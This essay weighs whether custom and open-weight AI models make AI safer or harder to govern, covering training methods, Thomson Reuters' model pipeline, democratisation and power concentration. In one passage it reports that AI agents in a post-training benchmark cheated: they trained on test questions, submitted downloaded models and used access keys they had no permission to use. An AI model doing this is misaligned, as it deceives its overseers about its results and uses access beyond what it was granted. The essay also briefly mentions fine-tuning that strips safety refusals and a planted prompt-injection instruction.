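# Whether individuals and firms designing their own AI models would make AI safer or harder to govern

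## How individuals and firms make their own AI models

A custom AI model is one that an individual or firm has trained, or changed by further training, for its own purposes. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Most custom models start from a base model, a general model that another company, the base developer, has trained at great expense. Alibaba and Google are both base developers. Anyone who adapts a base model is a downstream developer. When the base developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and change the model, which is then called open-weight whether or not its data and code are public. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, names the legal and news publisher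 Thomson Reuters, the code-editor company Cursor, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the discussion site Reddit among the firms that now customise models in depth.

People disagree about whether AI becomes safer as more individuals and firms make their own models, and about whether it becomes harder to govern. These are separate questions. AI becomes safer when expected harm falls. Expected harm is the probability of each thing that could go wrong multiplied by the damage it would do, added up across all of them. AI is governable when someone with authority, such as a regulator or a court, can see a system, set requirements for it, and have it changed or withdrawn when it falls short.

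A custom model can be safer than the one it replaces but harder to govern, or more dangerous but still governable. Suppose a hospital pharmacy downloads an open-weight model, trains it on the pharmacy's own records of drug interactions and runs it on its own machine. If the model makes fewer dangerous errors than the general chatbot that staff used before, patients are safer. But no regulator knows the model exists, and the developer of the base model cannot recall it. Now suppose a firm pays a large AI company to fine-tune a model on the AI company's servers, and the training makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The AI company can govern the model by reading its logs, imposing conditions and switching it off, but the model is more dangerous than the one it replaced.

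It matters who holds a model's weights, because the holder can alter the model or shut it down. Who holds them depends on how the downstream developer made the model.

### Methods, from least control to most

The lightest way to customize a model leaves its weights unchanged. A firm writes standing instructions for a general model and has software look up relevant documents and insert them into the prompt, a technique called retrieval. Strictly speaking, this produces no custom model. Whoever held the weights still holds them, and the firm pays only for use. Retrieval suits information that changes often or is too large to train into the model. It worked poorly at C3 AI, an enterprise-software company whose proprietary type system appears in no public training data. According to Lorica, retrieval alone gave a pass rate of 11% on an internal coding test there. Adding agents and tools brought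 frontier models (the most capable general models of the day) to about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that the desired answers become more probable. A customer can buy this from a closed provider, a company that does not publish its weights. Closed models usually require customers to use the company's hosted service, as IBM notes, so the provider keeps the weights and can monitor or withdraw the model. Reddit customised a moderation model with Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies saved versions of Amazon's models and managed machines to train them on. A December 2025 CNBC report, linked by Lorica, put Nova Forge's price at $100,000 a year.

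With an open-weight model the downstream developer can do the fine-tuning itself and keep the result. The cheapest common technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Take one matrix W with d rows and k columns, which holds dk numbers. Full fine-tuning may change every one of them. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it, the product of a d×r matrix B and an r×k matrix A, where r, the rank, is small. The adapted model computes with

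W′ = W + BA,

and training adjusts only the r(d + k) numbers in B and A. For d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Training has to keep extra working values in memory for every number it adjusts, so the saving in hardware is large. The saving has a cost, too. The product BA has rank r at most, so the correction can push the matrix's output in no more than 16 independent directions out of 4,096. That is often plenty for a fixed format or a narrow task. It is less obviously enough for a library of new facts.

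*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) shows how little hardware fine-tuning can take. Cersosimo compared nine open-weight models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 1,085 multiple-choice questions. He then fine-tuned five of them with LoRA-style add-ons, storing the frozen weights at four bits each to save memory, in a setup that fits on a single modest data-centre chip, the NVIDIA L4. On 108 questions held back from training, the best model gained 29 right answers, or 26.85 percentage points, and the smallest gained six. These gains probably overstate how well the method works. A script generated the questions from 158 distinct stems, and Cersosimo split them by topic, not by stem, so the training set may well have contained near-copies of the test questions. This overlap matters less for a narrow, repetitive task, where the developer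 wants the model to do well on questions close to those it was trained on.

This kind of work is cheap. One training service charges $0.40 per million tokens (word fragments) for Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, rising to $0.44 on 17 July 2026 (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). At the later rate, one pass over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each costs $4.40.

Developers can change a model more deeply through continued pre-training. A base developer pre-trains a model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A downstream developer can resume that process with text from its own field, usually mixed with general text so that the model keeps its other abilities. Cisco, for example, continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text. The downstream developer generally updates all the weights and holds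 the resulting model. Thomson Reuters used about 36,000 hours of time on GPUs, the type of chip that trains AI models, for this stage of its own model. That would have cost less than $190,000 if each hour cost the same as in the rest of the run.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer holds its weights, but much of what the student learns to do comes from the teacher. The developer pays for the teacher's answers and for the student's training. If the teacher is an open-weight model, the answers cost only what it takes to run it. Even well-funded companies use distillation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that Thinking Machines, an AI company whose founder came from OpenAI, used data from open models such as the Chinese Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training a model it otherwise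 built from scratch.

Training from scratch gives the maker control over everything: architecture, data and weights. It also costs far more than any of the other methods. A standard rule puts the arithmetic of training at roughly

C ≈ 6PD,

where P is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Thomson Reuters continued the pre-training of a model with 17 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens, which by this rule takes 2 × 10²² operations. The model that Thinking Machines built has 41 billion active parameters and went through 45 trillion tokens, which makes 1.1 × 10²⁵, or about 540 times as much.

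### One firm's pipeline

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news databases, has published more than most firms about how it made its model. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) gives two motives. General models were improving without any contribution to their training from the company's archive and experts, and customers were asking what they risked by depending on another company's architecture and prices. Kardos-Nyheim leads the research team that did the work, so this is an insider's account.

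The company tried easier options first. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Lorica that simple LoRA fine-tuning improved the tasks it targeted but made other capabilities worse. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe a different failure in *Thomson*, the company's technical report. To limit forgetting during continued pre-training, they tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each method protected general ability but reduced what the model learned about law by a similar amount. After the later training stages, none of these versions beat a model that had skipped continued pre-training. The two accounts are compatible if LoRA limits how much a model can learn, because its updates are small, but does not stop the model from forgetting when the training examples are narrow.

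The pipeline that replaced it starts from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that had already been through instruction training. Researchers from the company and Imperial College London first changed the model's values. They wrote prompts on contested political and historical subjects and neutral prompts on the same range of topics, recorded the model's internal activations for both sets, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction v. Then they edited the weight matrices so that the output along that direction shrank by a chosen fraction λ:

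vᵀ(W + ΔW) = (1 − λ)vᵀW.

Many edits satisfy this equation. The researchers chose the one that concentrates the change where it least affects the model's other predictions. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The preferred answers reflected a publicly drafted set of principles.

The resulting model, Snowdon, gained roughly 75 points on a 100-point scale of agreement with those principles, as scored by a panel of five language models. The final procedure took 210 GPU-hours, or about $1,100 at the average cost of the project's main run, but this counts only one editing trial, and the search for a good edit took many more. This cost matters for the proposal that users and organisations, not a few laboratories, should train their own values into models. The edit left general ability within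 a point of its starting value on the team's own monitoring tests, but lowered the score on a benchmark of legal tasks from the company Harvey from 70.6, for the unmodified Qwen model, to 56.3.

Continued pre-training came next. With the data company DatologyAI, the team cut a corpus of more than 19 trillion tokens down to 200 billion, in three roughly equal parts: proprietary documents, synthetic rewrites of those documents, and general material to guard against forgetting. One rewrite turned a dense court opinion into a short lesson with questions and answers, which is closer to the form in which a chatbot will need the knowledge. The training still eroded abilities that the base model had acquired in its instruction training. To recover them the team merged the two versions, taking a weighted average of the weights before and after:

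θ = αθ_after + (1 − α)θ_before.

They varied the learning rate, the number of tokens and α together, and found that hard training followed by a cautious merge produced better legal skill and general ability than gentle training did.

Four further stages trained the model to use what it had learned. The first two used preference optimisation, initially on general answers and then on long research tasks with tools. The last two used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, other programs score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a smaller sister model went through the first round of reinforcement learning, the share of its claims that the cited source supported rose from about 47% to 65%, and the share with no citation fell from 13% to about 1%. Chen and colleagues left out a separate stage of ordinary supervised fine-tuning because they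 had found that it causes rapid forgetting, even with broad data.

On the team's 24-test average, the finished model, Thomson-1.0-Large, scores 78.5, against 73.0 for Qwen3.5-397B and 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. That average deserves some suspicion, because the company designed many of the tests itself and about a third of the gain over Qwen comes from one test, political neutrality, where the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3. The coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. In a blind comparison of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred the Thomson system to each of five commercial rivals in 53% to 62% of cases. However, Thomson could draw on the company's licensed databases while the rivals had the open web, so the result reflects the model and databases together more than the model alone. So far, Thomson handles 5% to 10% of the model traffic in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant,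 mostly reviewing contracts in bulk, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still do much of the rest, as Hron told Lorica.

Thomson Reuters holds the weights of the large model and keeps them private. It has released the smaller, 35-billion-parameter version for academic and non-commercial use, according to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*. The final training run cost under $450,000 in GPU time, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole effort. Thomson Reuters describes the $40 million as covering talent and compute. Most of it went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse, and a second firm with a published recipe might spend less. That firm would still need a technical team, which at Thomson Reuters numbered up to three dozen people.

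### Renting the machinery

A downstream developer without such a team can rent training infrastructure through Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines. The company runs the training jobs on its machines, while the customer supplies the data and decides how the training should go. Tinker's documentation lists open-weight models from 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters, which customers can train with LoRA but not full fine-tuning. The company believes LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes, particularly reinforcement learning. The Thomson Reuters results do not contradict this, since LoRA fell short there when the aim was to add a large body of knowledge.

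Tinker charges by the token for reading input, generating text and training. Huynh, writing for a vendor of computing services, estimates that Tinker is cheap for short experiments and very large models, but costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs for small models that customers could run themselves. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses Tinker to improve models on financial tasks, according to Fortune (2026).

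Tinker customers can download the weights they have trained and run them anywhere. During training, they resemble the client of a closed provider described above, because the company that runs Tinker can see what passes through its machines. Once they have downloaded the weights, they resemble the hospital pharmacy.

In July 2026 Thinking Machines also released its own base model, Inkling, trained on 45 trillion tokens. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, but only 41 billion are active at a time because the model routes each input to the parts best suited to handle it. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone download, run and modify it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill nearly two terabytes, so few individuals could run it at home and most will have to rent computing power. Thinking Machines presents Inkling as a good base for customisation but concedes that it is "not the strongest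 overall model available today, open or closed". The company does not aim to earn money from the model itself. Its revenue comes from Tinker, which gives it a reason to release good weights for free.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A custom model gets most of its general ability from its base model, so its quality depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier. Kardos-Nyheim puts the lag at a few months, citing analyses by the research institute Epoch AI and Stanford's AI Index. Chen and colleagues think the lag is now even shorter. They estimate that Qwen3.5 matched the frontier of November 2025 and that their training made it better than some flagship models of June 2026, a gain of at most seven months of progress.

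Both estimates come from a company with an open-weight derivative to sell. The supporting table probably understates the gap because it omits some of the strongest closed models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap also varies by task. The open-weight Kimi K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on coding, 66.8 to 57.4, but trails it by almost four points on the overall average. "A few months" is a fair summary of the overall gap, though it doesn't reliably indicate the gap on any particular task.

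The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish open models. Fortune observed in July 2026 that Meta, once a leader in open models, had begun to focus more on closed ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a firm's dependence on the original base fades until it hardly matters, because each generation of the firm's model can start from the previous one. They acknowledge that some recent research suggests certain properties from pre-training survive later changes. A firm that keeps building on its own old model also misses any improvements in newer open bases, and Thomson Reuters itself has changed its root model many times and intends to keep doing so.

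### Agents that do the training

Making a model has required skill as well as money, but AI agents, which write code, run it and act on the results, have started to lower the skill barrier. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how well agents can handle post-training, the stage that turns a raw pre-trained model into a useful assistant. Each agent received one of four small base models, a target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starter code, data or advice on method. The GPU time cost at most about $30 per attempt.

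In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to write Python functions. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a LoRA training script and filtered out examples that resembled the test. Its first training run timed out, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. After nine hours and twenty minutes, Gemma's test score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. The use of Claude cost $4.62.

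Across all models and tests, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' original developers. The base models reached 18.1% without training when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, which suggests that the agents had largely taught them to answer in the right format. The agents did better on narrow tasks. On a test of calling software functions correctly, one agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. However, the agent only had to improve the model's score on that test, while Google was building a general assistant.

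Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol raised one small base model's average score from 4.5 to 36.5, compared with 44.8 for the official version. That closed 79% of the gap between the raw and official models, while the best agent in March closed 36%. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the March figure averages four base models. Results again varied by task. The agent's version beat the official model at function calling, 93.5 to 84.0, but scored far lower in creative writing, 13.6 to 49.2. An agent built on the open-weight Kimi K3 reached an average of 30.3, about level with 30.8 for one built on Claude Opus 4.8, so this kind of help does not depend on access to a closed model.

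Other researchers have worked on the procedure around the agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reviews several such systems. DataMaster keeps a branching record of attempts to assemble training data and reuses what worked. AutoTrainess breaks the job into explicit steps for planning, training and logging, and ANDES generates new data to address diagnosed weaknesses. RSI-Dojo itself produces practice tasks in bulk, so developers can train post-training skill into an agent's weights.

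Rank and colleagues caught some agents in the March experiment cheating. The agents trained on the test questions, submitted a finished model they had downloaded, or generated data with access keys they had found and had no permission to use. The researchers had another model check every submission and gave any agent that cheated the untrained model's score. Someone who has an agent make a custom model at home has no such check unless they build one, and a model trained on the test questions will score well on the test but perform worse in use.

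### What remains expensive

Pre-training a frontier model is still too expensive for almost everyone. Thomson Reuters contrasts its $40 million with frontier laboratories that have "typically spent billions of dollars on compute", as quoted in The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before it had released any model or product. The cheap methods described here all depend on somebody else having paid for pre-training, and a downstream developer who rejects every available base has no cheap alternative.

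Good data costs more than the price of a training run suggests. Kardos-Nyheim argues that compute is no longer the binding constraint and that firms instead lack a deep body of specialist text and people who know what a correct answer looks like. His employer sells both and so benefits from this claim, but its own spending is consistent with what he says. Partner-level lawyers worked full-time for months to write marking schemes for hard research questions, listing every component a correct answer must contain. Other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between pairs of answers. Even specialists can disagree about how good an answer is. When three of them scored the same answers out of ten on LEXam, a benchmark of law-school exam questions, their scores differed by nearly two points on average. Unless such differences were reconciled, a model trained on the scores would learn a mix of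 incompatible standards.

Evaluation is the step that a small developer can most easily skip. Fine-tuning can damage abilities the developer did not mean to change, including the refusals that serve as safeguards, and the developer will not find out without testing for them. To catch such losses, Thomson Reuters ran a broad set of general tests at each stage, and its specialists wrote more than 11,000 additional test items for 20 internal benchmarks. It replaces tests once they are too easy for its models. C3 AI has run its training process five times as stronger open models have appeared, and a developer has to start testing again from the beginning with each new base model.

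## Whether custom models give people more say over AI

Advocates of custom models often describe them as a way to democratise AI. The phrase has several meanings, and a change that advances one of them can leave the others where they were. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues separate four:

- Democratising use means making AI cheaper and easier for a wide range of people to use.
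- Democratising development means helping more people to design, build and adapt AI systems.
- Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns beyond the companies that build and control it, for example through taxation.
- Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects some influence over who may use, develop and share it, and on what terms.

Custom models let more people develop AI, almost by definition, but they don't necessarily give more people a say in how it is governed. Suppose fifty letting agencies in a city all screen tenants with the same general chatbot, and then each agency trains a screening model on its own past lettings. Fifty organisations now shape the models used, instead of one. A tenant whom an agency rejects has no more influence over the criteria than before, and a tenants' association that wants a criterion dropped must persuade fifty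 agencies rather than one company. If the city instead commissioned a single screening model and let an assembly of tenants and landlords set its criteria, more people would help govern the model even though only a few developed it.

Seger and colleagues think governance takes precedence when these aims conflict. They consider wider access valuable only if the people it affects would want it, and sometimes those people would prefer a restriction, as with certain medicines. An AI tool for drug discovery mainly benefits pharmaceutical researchers, but anyone with access could use it to look for toxins. Part of this view is open to objection, because people in free societies write books and software without asking a majority first, and most of us value that freedom for its own sake. But the objection is strongest for a model that affects only its owner, and the letting agencies' models affect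 every applicant.

### The case for shaping one's own model

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay from July 2026, makes a case for custom models that goes beyond access. It starts from the nature of knowledge and ends with the ownership of weights. In outline:

1. Much useful knowledge is local, tacit (people can use it without being able to state it) and always changing. Human values also sit in individual heads.
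2. No central developer can gather all this into one general model.
3. Users cannot make up the difference with instructions, because instructions change a general model's surface and leave its deeper habits alone.
4. Local knowledge and values must therefore enter a model's weights, and must keep entering them as they change.
5. The people who hold the knowledge and values are best placed to put them there, so models that their owners have shaped will serve those owners better than a general model can.

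The company gives the example of a chef working out a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging a display. Each has a mix of goals that an outsider would struggle to identify, and a different shop would have different ones. The company makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to express and no relevant knowledge is hidden.

Applied to values, the argument becomes what Thinking Machines calls decentralised alignment. Today a few laboratories decide what values their models have. Each trains its next model partly on the outputs and judgments of the last one, so a single character passes down the generations and every user gets it. The company would prefer many models, "raised in different places", that disagree, compete and learn from one another. (It also warns that whoever captured a single source of values would gain great power, which is a separate argument.)

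Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only the conclusion that custom models give their owners more say over AI. This extends to people in general only if owners speak for everyone their models affect.

### Whether a central developer can gather local knowledge

Thinking Machines cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the economist Friedrich Hayek for its premises about knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. He granted that well-chosen experts might hold scientific knowledge best, but thought they would lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. In his view, statistics cannot convey such facts to a planner, because they lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences often matter.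 Hayek concluded that the final decision should rest with the "man on the spot".

Hayek's argument doesn't fully support Thinking Machines' case. Hayek asked who should decide, and a shopkeeper who consults a general model and then sets her own prices doesn't need a custom model to make her own decisions. He also wrote that decentralisation "answers only part of our problem", since people with local knowledge must still fit their decisions to everyone else's. Prices make this possible in a market. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without knowing why. Thinking Machines doesn't identify anything that would coordinate thousands of separately customised models the way prices coordinate a market. Prices also tend to leave out costs to third parties, such as pollution, unless the law adds them. Competition among tenant-screening models could similarly neglect the harm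 to rejected applicants.

Economists disagree about whether AI undermines Hayek's premise. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, took Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with this kind of knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI increasingly turns tacit knowledge into something an organisation can store and copy. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn such things at its headquarters from detailed sales data.

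They work this out in a model with two local managers and a headquarters. Let v be the value that a little more effort by a manager adds when the manager and headquarters run that manager's site together. Directing both sites jointly multiplies this value by λ. A manager working alone could realise only a fraction of it, α. The parties divide their earnings by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution across the groups that could form. Part of a manager's reward for effort is the same whoever owns the sites. The rest is λv/6 if headquarters owns them, and v/6 + αv/2 if the managers do. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the sites, so central ownership is certain to produce more overall whenever it gives the managers the larger reward too, which happens when

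λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, for instance, joint direction has to add more than 60% to the value of a manager's effort.

In Hayek's world this inequality does not matter. Each site is worthless without knowledge that only its manager holds, so headquarters gains nothing from owning a site without its manager, and total output is higher when managers own the sites. Once AI has turned that knowledge into data or weights that headquarters can own, the advantages of coordination apply again. This is a forecast about transformative AI, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig define as AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. They find that early evidence on firm size and industry concentration is largely consistent with the forecast, though that evidence concerns earlier information technology.

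Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the transfer can also go in the opposite direction. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains sits at headquarters, while a manual already codifies many local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting and stock control that used to require a large company, and she might then leave the franchise. Goldfarb's argument requires many people to have access to capable AI but not to own the weights, so a cheap general model might help the restaurant owner leave just as well.

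The Thinking Machines argument is also in tension with itself. If the chef cannot state what she knows, she cannot write it into training examples, and her custom model will lack it just as a general model does. Training on preferences partly solves this, because a lawyer who can't explain why one answer is better can still choose it, as lawyers did for Thomson Reuters. But a large AI company could also hire lawyers to do this. The second premise, that such knowledge cannot be gathered centrally, therefore seems too strong to me. The owner does have easier access to the knowledge, more reason to collect it and, in some cases, permission that an outsider lacks.

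### Community and public models

In the best local examples, the builders have permission and a motive that a central developer lacks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that has been building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings under the control of the communities that gave them. A central developer could presumably train such a model if it had the recordings, but it has little commercial reason to try. People here gained a say over AI through the licence on the data as much as through possession of the weights.

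Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. This is unusually open, since none of the sixteen notable open-weight releases that Mozilla examined included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Outsiders can use the data and code to check what went into the Swiss model and to build on it. But publishing them gives Swiss citizens no vote on how the model behaves. Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, presents both projects as successes but reports nothing that shows whether the models perform well or reflect local values.

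Many people can also build a single model together. According to Seger and colleagues, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world worked for a year on BLOOM, a language model that operates in 46 languages. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the work and the French government funded it. Contributors to a shared model have to settle their differences, or at least agree on a procedure for doing so. People who each own a separate model have more freedom, but their models give them no occasion to settle differences with one another.

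### Whether knowledge and values must enter the weights

An owner who has knowledge that a general model lacks could supply it in documents instead of training a custom model. Thinking Machines responds that if prompts change a model only superficially, it never really adopts the user's values, but if they can change it deeply, an attacker's prompt can too, which makes the model unsafe.

The company cites Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2026) for the second half of this. Gwern, an independent writer, proposes a personal model that learns to emulate one user's values and preferences, and gives several reasons for training the weights. Even a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of millions of tokens cannot hold a lifetime of relevant reading and correspondence, and retrieval misses things nobody thinks to search for. Examples in a prompt mostly help a model locate a kind of answer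 it learned in training. If it learned nothing suitable, more examples help little, which he says is why 100,000 tokens of his prose will not make a chatbot write like him. Correcting a model also leaves its weights unchanged, so an hour spent doing so is largely wasted.

His security argument is more speculative. A general chatbot must be ready to serve anyone, so it has no firm basis for refusing a planted instruction to email someone's passwords abroad. A model that had learned one person's goals might read such an instruction without following it, much as its owner would read a phishing email.

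Much of Gwern's evidence is his own experience, and some of it weakens the case for custom models. Since mid-2025 he has had steadily better fiction from ordinary chatbots by making them brainstorm, criticise and revise at length. He now doubts that they lack anything except suitable prompting, though he still finds their critical judgment poor. He also concedes that ordinary fine-tuning has a serious weakness. A model often memorises a training document in one form and cannot use it to answer a question phrased in another. Putting the document in the prompt works better. Rewriting each training document in many forms narrows the gap, and Thomson Reuters did this with its legal archive.

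A firm can test on its own tasks whether to give a model documents or train it, and C3 AI has published some results. On its internal coding test, as reported above, retrieval alone scored 11%, and agents and tools brought frontier models to about 60%. Lorica interprets this as a sign that the models had the information but had not learned how C3's type system worked. The 11% score is evidence against relying on retrieval alone. But the rise to 60% came without training C3's knowledge into the weights, so most of the recorded improvement came from better use of documents and tools. The models still fell about 40 points short of a full score and took two minutes per answer, which would matter a great deal to a programmer who asks fifty questions a day.

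The comparison is incomplete because neither figure is a score for Narwhal, C3's own fine-tuned model. C3 also has a commercial interest in the result, since it uses Narwhal for coding, documentation, customer support and agent tools on the platform it offers to businesses. It published the figures in a post explaining why it fine-tunes its own models. C3 also chose the test, and training would probably help most with a private system that no general model has seen, and less with a subject like contract law.

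Documents are also quicker to update than models. If a supplier goes bankrupt this morning, a shop can correct a file in a minute, while a model trained last month will keep recommending the supplier until someone retrains it. This is a problem for an argument that starts from how quickly local knowledge changes. Thinking Machines answers that owners should keep adapting their models. Gwern would update the weights during use, which he estimates would cost more than three times as much as normal running, and he advises designers to plan for over $1,000 a month per user. In summer 2026 he was still exploring a first prototype. Meanwhile, documents can supply some of the lasting memory he wants. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, Newton describes a method in which a language model sorts source documents into linked notes and updates them as new material arrives. This is an anecdote from a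 journalist about his own productivity, but the notes do persist between sessions.

Values may be different, because they change more slowly than stock levels and an owner wants them to apply in situations that no document covers. Thomson Reuters trained a chosen set of principles into a model's weights at modest cost, but a well-written prompt might have done nearly as well. Testing this would require giving one model a set of principles in a prompt, training another on the same principles, and comparing the two on cases that neither the prompt nor the training covered. The third premise depends on such a comparison, and Thinking Machines doesn't report one.

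### Nadella on the sovereignty of a firm

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, makes a related argument about companies' independence. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he predicted that "the sovereignty of a firm" would be the year's most discussed AI topic, according to Digiday's *‘A multi-model world’*. He advised companies to use many models, supply their own context, and distil the results into "models that I control as my IP". Heise's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* paraphrases him as saying that a company is sovereign if it can put its data and implicit knowledge into its models' weights.

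A firm without its own weights still seems to have some sovereignty. Firms want sovereignty partly so that they can carry on when a supplier raises its prices or withdraws a product. A firm that holds good weights and can run them has that ability, but so, to a large extent, does a firm that can switch among several rented models. Switching is more plausible in the world of many models that Nadella describes. Owned weights have a clearer advantage in protecting know-how, because a firm that runs its model on its own machines doesn't have to send its methods to an outside company with every query.

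Firms may also want protection from foreign governments, but owning a model's weights provides less of this than Nadella suggests. He ranked the location of the data centre as the least important factor and thought encryption with locally held keys would be enough. Heise points out that Microsoft, as an American company, remains subject to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities obtain data in certain circumstances. A European firm that trains a model on Microsoft's servers may therefore own the weights and still be exposed to US data requests. Nadella's definition of sovereignty also suits Microsoft commercially, because it sells the cloud services on which many firms would build such models.

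### Whose say increases

A firm that trains its own model has more say over its suppliers, but its workers may end up with less say. Thinking Machines writes of "individuals" and "organizations" aligning AI to their own values as though the two went together, but an employer decides what its model learns and does not always share the priorities of the staff whose work supplies the training data. Workers may also lose bargaining power, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model. If a café manager owns her store and ovens, learning the neighbourhood's tastes increases the business's earnings and gives her something to fall back on if negotiations with the franchise break down. If the franchise owns the store and also has a model trained on what she knows, she loses that fallback and part of her reason to learn. On this account, training its own model can make a firm less dependent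 on its experts as well as on its AI supplier.

Thinking Machines would answer that the best organisations continuously cultivate their people's knowledge and want AI that works alongside them. It cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back onto an automated production line to develop their skills. This may well be good management where knowledge changes fast, but a company in a slower-changing field might reasonably decide that one good round of training is enough. The approach also gives workers no claim on the model. They would need to get one through contracts, unions or law.

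A custom model can also be local to a company without being local to the groups that use its service. Reddit customised its moderation model with Amazon's tools, and Lorica reports that the company says it now misses fewer threats and uses one model for work that used to take several. Reddit is closer to its users than Amazon is, but it is still remote from any one discussion group on the site, and a single moderation model for the whole site could override a group's customs much as a general model would.

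People outside the organisation are in an even weaker position. Where switching is easy, defenders of decentralised alignment can fairly reply that these people may go elsewhere, since many owners with different values offer more choice than one laboratory does. A reader who dislikes how one news site's chatbot treats politics can try another. But a tenant in a city with few vacant flats cannot shop around for a more favourable screening model, particularly if she never learns why an agency turned her down. If she had a personal model of the kind Gwern proposes, it could write her a better application, but the agency would still set the criteria.

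Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, doubts that ordinary people will control large models. In his view, the "democratisation" of AI usually means that more businesses get access. Communities might control small, specialised systems, but large language models need so much data, labour, money and energy that only powerful organisations can build and maintain them. He argues that giving people a mid-sized model to run themselves does not help, because they still lack the other resources needed to create one.

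Open weights have weakened this objection but not removed it. A downstream developer can now change a large model's knowledge, style and values and keep the result, which gives them real control over that copy. Rehak is still right that downstream developers have no say in what a base developer puts into pre-training, or whether it publishes the next model. Cost and difficulty also remain obstacles, even for skilled developers. In a 2026 survey of 1,411 developers about open models by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, and 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising. People who don't write software would presumably find it harder. Gwern himself expects that most people will never want to run their own servers and would keep personal models on secure rented machines.

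Most of these advocates stand to gain from customisation. Thinking Machines earns its revenue from a training service, Gwern has founded a startup to build personal models, and Microsoft and C3 AI sell to firms that want their own AI. Their opponents also have a commercial interest because, as Thinking Machines notes, a laboratory that offers one model to everyone benefits from absorbing what makes each customer distinct. These motives are a reason to want the missing evidence, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong. The most important missing evidence is a direct comparison of trained models with well-prompted general ones on tests that neither side designed.

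An owner could choose to share control of a model. Seger and colleagues describe representative deliberation, in which organisers choose a panel by lot to reflect the affected population, inform its members and let them deliberate. They prefer this to open consultation, where participants select themselves and so have a weaker claim to speak for others. The letting agencies could put their screening criteria to a panel of the city's tenants and landlords and train their models to follow its answers. For all fifty agencies to do this, the city would have to require it or every owner would have to volunteer.

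## Whether many developers would prevent a concentration of power

Many people want individuals and firms to make their own models because they fear a concentration of power, in which a small number of people control the most capable AI and nobody else can overrule them. How concentrated power is depends largely on who holds the weights. One company or government could hold every advanced model. A few closed laboratories could compete for customers, who can switch suppliers but never hold the weights. Or many individuals and firms could hold models that they can run and change without anyone's permission. Today a few closed laboratories lead, and a much larger group of owners works with open-weight models that are some months behind.

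The argument for having many developers has three premises. The first is that when a few people control advanced AI, they are tempted to abuse it and others are tempted to seize it. The second is that this control is dispersed when more people and firms make their own models. The third is that dispersal does less harm than concentration would, even though it gives capable AI to some careless and malicious people. The argument needs all three, because someone who fears concentrated power might still prefer a few closely regulated laboratories to a million developers.

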